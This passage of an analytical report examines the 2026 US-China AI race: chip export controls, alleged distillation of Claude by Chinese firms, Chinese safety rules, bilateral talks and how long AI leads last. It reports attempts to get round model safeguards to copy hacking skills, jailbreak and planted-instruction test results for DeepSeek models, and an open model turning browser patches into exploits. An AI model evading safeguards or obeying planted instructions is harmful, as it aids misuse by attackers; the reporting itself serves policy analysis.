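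Other claims are less certain. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says only that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad. Before November it was unclear whether this was legal, although the bureau now maintains that its older rules already covered data centres used mainly by a Chinese company.

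US export controls made some of this conduct illegal. A Chinese company that bought Nvidia's best chips in 2021 was an ordinary customer. It may have wanted the chips because of the race, but it had no reason to hide the purchase until the United States banned such sales.

### Copying American models

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's computers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, exchanging more than 16 million messages and replies with it (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress that month and accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

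The accusations grew during the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns since February to seven companies, all based in China. It gives totals for five of them, but these cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
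| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Many of the requests were meant to extract the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's replies and saved some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

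On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused five of the same companies and a sixth, StepFun. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes their view that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and one detail suggests it did not. Anthropic says the requests it received in this way included some from engineers building a Chinese police database and some from a user it believed was linked to the Chinese army. A government running the operation would be unlikely to want such material sent to an American company.

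These remain allegations by Anthropic, a competitor, and by the government of a rival state. The counts also do not show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the counts do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

In July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), pointing to the very short time between the release of leading American models and Chinese ones. This is weak evidence either way, because a short gap leaves less time for copying but could also result from fast copying. The ministry made a better argument in its reply to the three agencies, translated in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said that distillation is a neutral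 technique that developers everywhere use, and that American companies have distilled Chinese models.

Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, and Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept it when researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The dispute is about permission. Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while Anthropic does not allow access from China. The ministry calls such limits unfair terms imposed by dominant companies. Unfair terms might excuse breaking a contract, but not using stolen credit cards and login details, as Anthropic says resellers of access to Claude did. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American developers are themselves accused of training on data taken without permission, which leaves them open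 to a charge of hypocrisy.

A company's position in the race explains copying more directly than it explains other conduct, because a company has little reason to copy a worse model. But being behind doesn't fully explain copying, since Mistral is also behind and Anthropic's September report names only Chinese companies. Chinese developers are also short of chips, which makes a method that saves computing power more valuable to them, and American companies would find it hard to sue them.

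Copying a model can also make AI less safe without anyone choosing to neglect safety. Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from another can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic also says that Zhipu's staff looked for weak safeguards, switching to an older Claude model and another American company's best model after protections on Claude Fable spoiled an attempt to copy its hacking skills.

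Anthropic, the leader, responded to the copying by becoming more secretive. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and early results suggested that the new safeguards cut the data copiers obtained by 90% to 99%. The copying did not visibly make Anthropic hurry, since its November delay came after the copying campaigns.

### Competing without the best model

Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that cannot charge as much as the leader may gain more by giving its model away, because outsiders then build on it and the leader has more trouble keeping prices high. China's Commerce Ministry noted with satisfaction that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

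Being behind partly explains this strategy. Mistral and, for years, Meta also released open models while they were behind. But Meta closed its newest model while it was still behind, and OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models, and Singh reports concern about this at one leading Chinese laboratory.

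China is also trying to replace American chips with its own. In December 2025, days after Trump said he would allow H200 sales, White House AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing may have been bargaining. But if Sacks was right, the government was willing to slow its own AI companies to gain independence from American suppliers, which suggests that it was not desperate to reach AGI first.

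China's plans for using AI suggest similar priorities. Under the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the government aims to have AI agents and devices in more than 70% of key areas of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models some months behind the best.

China has also asked for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, three days after the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*. China's proposals emphasize sharing the technology with poorer countries and opposing monopolies. A country that is behind would benefit from both, but neither is a call for everyone to slow down.

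### Whether Chinese developers neglect safety

China began to regulate chatbots early. Since August 2023, developers have had to assess the security of many generative AI services and register them with the government before offering them to the public. The United States had no comparable requirement at the time. Later Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated content, and a government framework from September 2025 covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control over AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about them.

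This counts against the idea that a country which is behind will sacrifice all caution to catch up. But the binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots say to the public, including whether they uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would do little to stop an unreleased model from escaping during a test. The government also softened the 2023 rules after publishing a stricter draft, probably because it did not want to hold its companies back.

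In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick to bypass the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

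These differences are too large to dismiss, even though CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls and had an interest in the result. But they concern only one company, DeepSeek, and models from 2025. The tests measured resistance to misuse, not how carefully DeepSeek trains its models or whether it could lose control of them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested leading models from both countries that year for more extreme dangers, such as helping to make weapons or deceiving people, and found that none crossed its most serious thresholds.

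The Future of Life Institute's safety grades, described in the previous section, help separate the effect of being Chinese from that of being behind. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, while the three American and European companies outside the frontier, Meta, xAI and Mistral, averaged 0.77. So the weak grades do not seem to be specific to China. However, only two of these six companies, Z.ai and Meta, answered the questionnaire, and three companies in each group are too few to be sure.

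### Talks between the two governments

In 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI. Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

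On 20 September, American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another exchange in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general.

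The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, and says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech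 disputes linger*.

Each government has also made clear what it will not give up, and neither Trump nor Xi supports slowing AI down. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the best chips "crown jewels" and said they were not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry wants talks between equals and has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule and over any action against Chinese companies for distillation.

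Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far requires either country to pause, so their agreements would not change the gap between them. The incident channel could still prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. It would do less to enable the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because a company can speed up without causing an incident.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

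China was trying to make its own chips before this race began. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan aimed to reduce dependence on foreign semiconductors, and in 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China was behind in chips then too, and that may still explain the policy, but the relevant gap is in manufacturing and opened long before there were capable chatbots. The American export controls probably strengthened the policy by showing that the supply could be cut off.

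Spying on foreign companies also has a long history, and the countries that do it are not always behind. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies in metals, nuclear power and solar energy, though Chinese companies were by then the world's largest makers of solar panels. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, though American officials say they do not steal secrets to help American businesses.

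General rivalry with China explains much of what the United States has done. It introduced its first chip controls nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, and justified them mainly by China's military modernisation and surveillance. The United States and its allies had also restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for decades during the Cold War. Countries that are behind use export controls too. China is behind in AI but dominates the processing of rare earths, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need and cannot easily get elsewhere, and in 2025 it restricted their export. It also blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

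The two countries' positions in the race explain how they obstruct each other better than they explain why. Chinese companies copy American models because those models are better, and the United States withholds chips because it controls the best ones. If China took the lead in models next year, American companies might start copying Chinese models, but the two governments would still have most of their current reasons to obstruct each other.

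## Evidence on how long leads last and what they are worth

The United States and China both act as though a lead in AI is very valuable. It matters whether they are right, because a competitor has a strong reason to gamble, steal or attack only if winning is much better than coming second. How much better it is depends on how long leads last and what a leader can do before others catch up.

### How far apart the competitors are

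Among the top American companies, first place changes hands within weeks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. By its estimates, Google took first place from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. Google regained the lead on 19 February 2026 and lost it after 14 days. Even these changes are uncertain. An earlier edition of the index put GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that took the lead in December, two points behind Google's model. In late April the best released models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, and OpenAI's score had an error range of 156 to 167.

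The gap between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). Its newest data on this gap are from December 2025. More recent studies mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

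Government evaluators have made their own estimates. The American testing centre, CAISI, compared Z.ai's newest model with earlier American ones in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same skill.

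| Evaluator and date | Follower | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

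To measure a gap in months, an evaluator finds an older leading model that the follower's model can match, then counts the time since the older one came out. The two scores rarely match exactly, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to handle this. The evaluator can use the leading model that scores just above the follower, use the one just below it, or draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores. Depending on the method, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, is anywhere from five to eight and a half months behind.

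| Comparison | Gap for Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, slightly weaker (150.0, August 2025) | 8.5 months |
| A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4, April 2026) | 7 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, slightly stronger (153.5, November 2025) | 5 months |

Epoch AI's own method also allows for error in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the follower as caught up if it scores higher than the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gives the four-month figure. If the best estimate of the follower's score has to be higher than the older model's, the gap grows to six months.

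The measured gap between models depends even more on the choice of test. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are almost equal in school mathematics but far apart on a programming test that CAISI has never published.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (PUMaC) | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
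| Writing software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7% | 78.0% |

An easy test hides the gap between two models because both get nearly everything right. Developers can also tune their models to published tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may exaggerate it because the open models are run on inferior outside services.

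This helps to explain why some reports say the gap has nearly vanished. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, based on DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's 83.4. That figure doesn't measure how long DeepSeek would need to make up the 2.3 points, and only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese.

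Measured gaps can also shift when an index's method changes. Tom's Hardware's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro 18 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Artificial Analysis had recently revised its method, which may explain the difference. Unreleased models could also make the true gap larger.

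Most careful estimates are consistent with a gap of roughly four to eight months. By the standards of the race models, China is therefore behind, but not hopelessly.

### Why leads might grow

A gap can matter more over time even if it stays the same in months. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR last updated its list of horizons in May, the list included no Chinese model newer than November 2025, so it can't be used to measure the current gap between the countries. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. A model six months behind on the same trend would have a horizon of about eight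 and a half hours, a larger difference than six months made when horizons doubled more slowly.

If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same length could be worth far more. Some economic models predict that many years of progress would be compressed into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once a developer's AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as would have taken five years at the old speed. The follower then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but the difference in capability is ten times as large as before.

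Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based the best-known case for a decisive advantage on this possibility. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. The speed-up is also uncertain, since experiments still need chips and time to run.

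Money and computing power could widen the gap more gradually. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company would benefit from controls that held back its Chinese rivals, but other evidence supports its argument. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to chips, and that better defences against distillation were causing problems for DeepSeek. It says the gap could grow to nine months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the race will depend on economic staying power and that Chinese developers of open models will run short of funds first. The effect on their models would appear three to nine months later.

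### Why leads might not last

Followers have kept up with far less money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, more than 600 times Z.ai's 2025 figure. Yet they judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that had produced Anthropic's growth.

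People disagree about how followers catch up. Anthropic emphasises distillation, while Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that copying is not the main explanation. This matters because a leader can defend itself against distillation but can't easily stop rivals from learning that a technique works or working it out for themselves. Copying may also transfer some skills better than others. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of website programming. But in the hacking tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference.

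Slow adoption could also limit what a lead is worth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect organisations to take decades to rearrange their work around AI. If they are right, a rival has plenty of time to catch up before the leader has made full use of its model. Rivals also try to close the gap. China has spent heavily on its own chips, and the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after only four years.

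So far the gap has been surprisingly stable. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of about three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of that range. These records show that followers can keep pace with rapid progress, but not what would happen if AI made research ten times as fast, which hasn't happened yet.

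### What second place is worth

For a company, second place can be worth a lot. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at about $65 billion in July, while its best model was about six months behind. But that value may not last, since a price war could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. Followers' cheaper models also make first place less valuable. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task to run Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so a customer with such tasks has little reason to pay for the leader. But Interconnects expects closed models to keep their advantage with users who constantly bring new problems.

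The worst outcome of losing the race is much worse for a state than for a company, because a bankrupt company's investors and staff can move to the winner, while a state has no such escape. The likely outcome for a state may still be mild. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state that comes second stays safe from conquest. It can also use slightly older AI to run factories and develop medicines. If it receives the same benefits as the leader six months later, and values benefits 5% less for each year of delay, the delay reduces their total value by only about 2.5%.

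Military and intelligence work is different because each side's success depends on outperforming the other. A six-month lead in hacking might let a state break into systems that its rival cannot yet defend.

The value of second place has a large effect on the gamble in the first section. The most dangerous shortcut that a competitor would accept has a chance of disaster of

e(p′ − p)/(1 − e(1 − p′)),

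where second place is worth 1 − e. The table uses the earlier numbers, so the shortcut raises a close follower's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.4 and a leader's from 0.7 to 0.8.

| Value of second place (first = 1) | Largest risk a close follower accepts | Largest risk a leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.975 | 0.8% | 0.3% |

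A follower will take almost any risk if second place is worth nothing, but has little reason to gamble if it only means getting the same benefits six months later. A high value for second place still does not make the race safe, because even a 0.8% chance of disaster would be a very large risk for everyone else.

A laggard also has less reason to attack when the lead is likely to be short. In the earlier example, it gets 0.32 a year if it fights now. If it doesn't fight, it gets 0.24 a year while the leader has its new advantage and 0.52 a year if the old balance of power returns. At the same 5% discount rate, it should attack only if it expects the advantage to last more than about 24 years.

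That assumes the leader doesn't attack first. A leader that knows its advantage is temporary also has a reason to attack before losing it. If the leader attacked during a brief period of superiority, the laggard could expect only 0.04 a year. The laggard should therefore still strike first if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above about 42%. A brief advantage may make the laggard more afraid of war soon, even though it no longer fears permanent domination.

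### Beliefs about the prize

Competitors act on the prize they expect, even if they turn out to be wrong about it. IANS reported that on 29 September 2026, the day he signed the accord with AI companies, President Trump said of superintelligence that "you're probably not going to have a second place". This is the case in the first row of the table. A leader who believed it would accept a 12.5% chance of disaster for a modest improvement in its odds, and a close follower would accept 75%. Trump has not behaved quite like such a leader, since he also agreed to talks with China about AI incidents. He may have been exaggerating, but Chinese officials still have to decide how seriously to take him.

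In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. They said it encourages haste and a view of other countries as enemies, which makes it harder to discuss safety or share the benefits, and that it can start the race it describes. They distinguished this danger from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Their argument is plausible, but it relies mostly on reasoning about incentives rather than measurements of how much such talk changes decisions.

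The reaction to Kimi K3 illustrates how quickly beliefs can change. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 17 July, the day after the model's release, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described it as support for David Sacks, who opposed new rules for AI. Sacks held this view before Kimi K3 appeared, but the model's result on a website programming test was already being used to argue about national policy. Six days later, the British and American evaluators published their hacking test results, which were much less alarming.

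This anxiety also draws on other supposed Chinese advantages, but Qian finds many of them weak. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Abundant electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. She warns that getting further ahead could become a permanent excuse for not regulating the speed of AI development.

The belief that China is racing to AGI may also be wrong. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues share his doubts, which are consistent with the Chinese government's targets for spreading AI through the economy. But DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, and a government could keep a military project secret. The evidence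 is therefore stronger on China's public priorities than on whether it is racing in secret. If American leaders act as though China is racing, China might start to race because it fears what they would do with a lead.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Amodei told ChinaTalk that America needs to be ahead partly because "if we're not ahead, there's this racing dynamic". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

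The arithmetic is sound if China keeps going at full speed, but the result depends heavily on the measured size of the lead. Given the range Epoch AI found, the United States could lose anywhere from 4 to 14 months without falling behind. It could use the lead only once. After a six-month pause that used up a six-month lead, the two countries would be level, and the United States would have to race again unless it had reached an agreement in the meantime.

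Efforts to enlarge the lead can also reduce the safety it is supposed to provide. Export controls slow the follower without making the leader hurry, although they may make the follower more hostile. Qian notes that some Americans also want to widen the gap by having AI improve itself faster. That would bring the most dangerous systems sooner and leave the leader less time to prepare for them.

Leading developers have sometimes used their lead to work on safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after a long period of testing and work on safeguards, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). OpenAI and Anthropic were several months ahead of China in 2026, but their delays that year lasted only weeks, perhaps because their leads over American rivals were much shorter. The American government has not used the national lead to slow development.

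A lead can give other people time to prepare even if nobody uses it to slow down. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period when defenders can use the best AI to fix their systems before attackers have anything comparable. But in October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.
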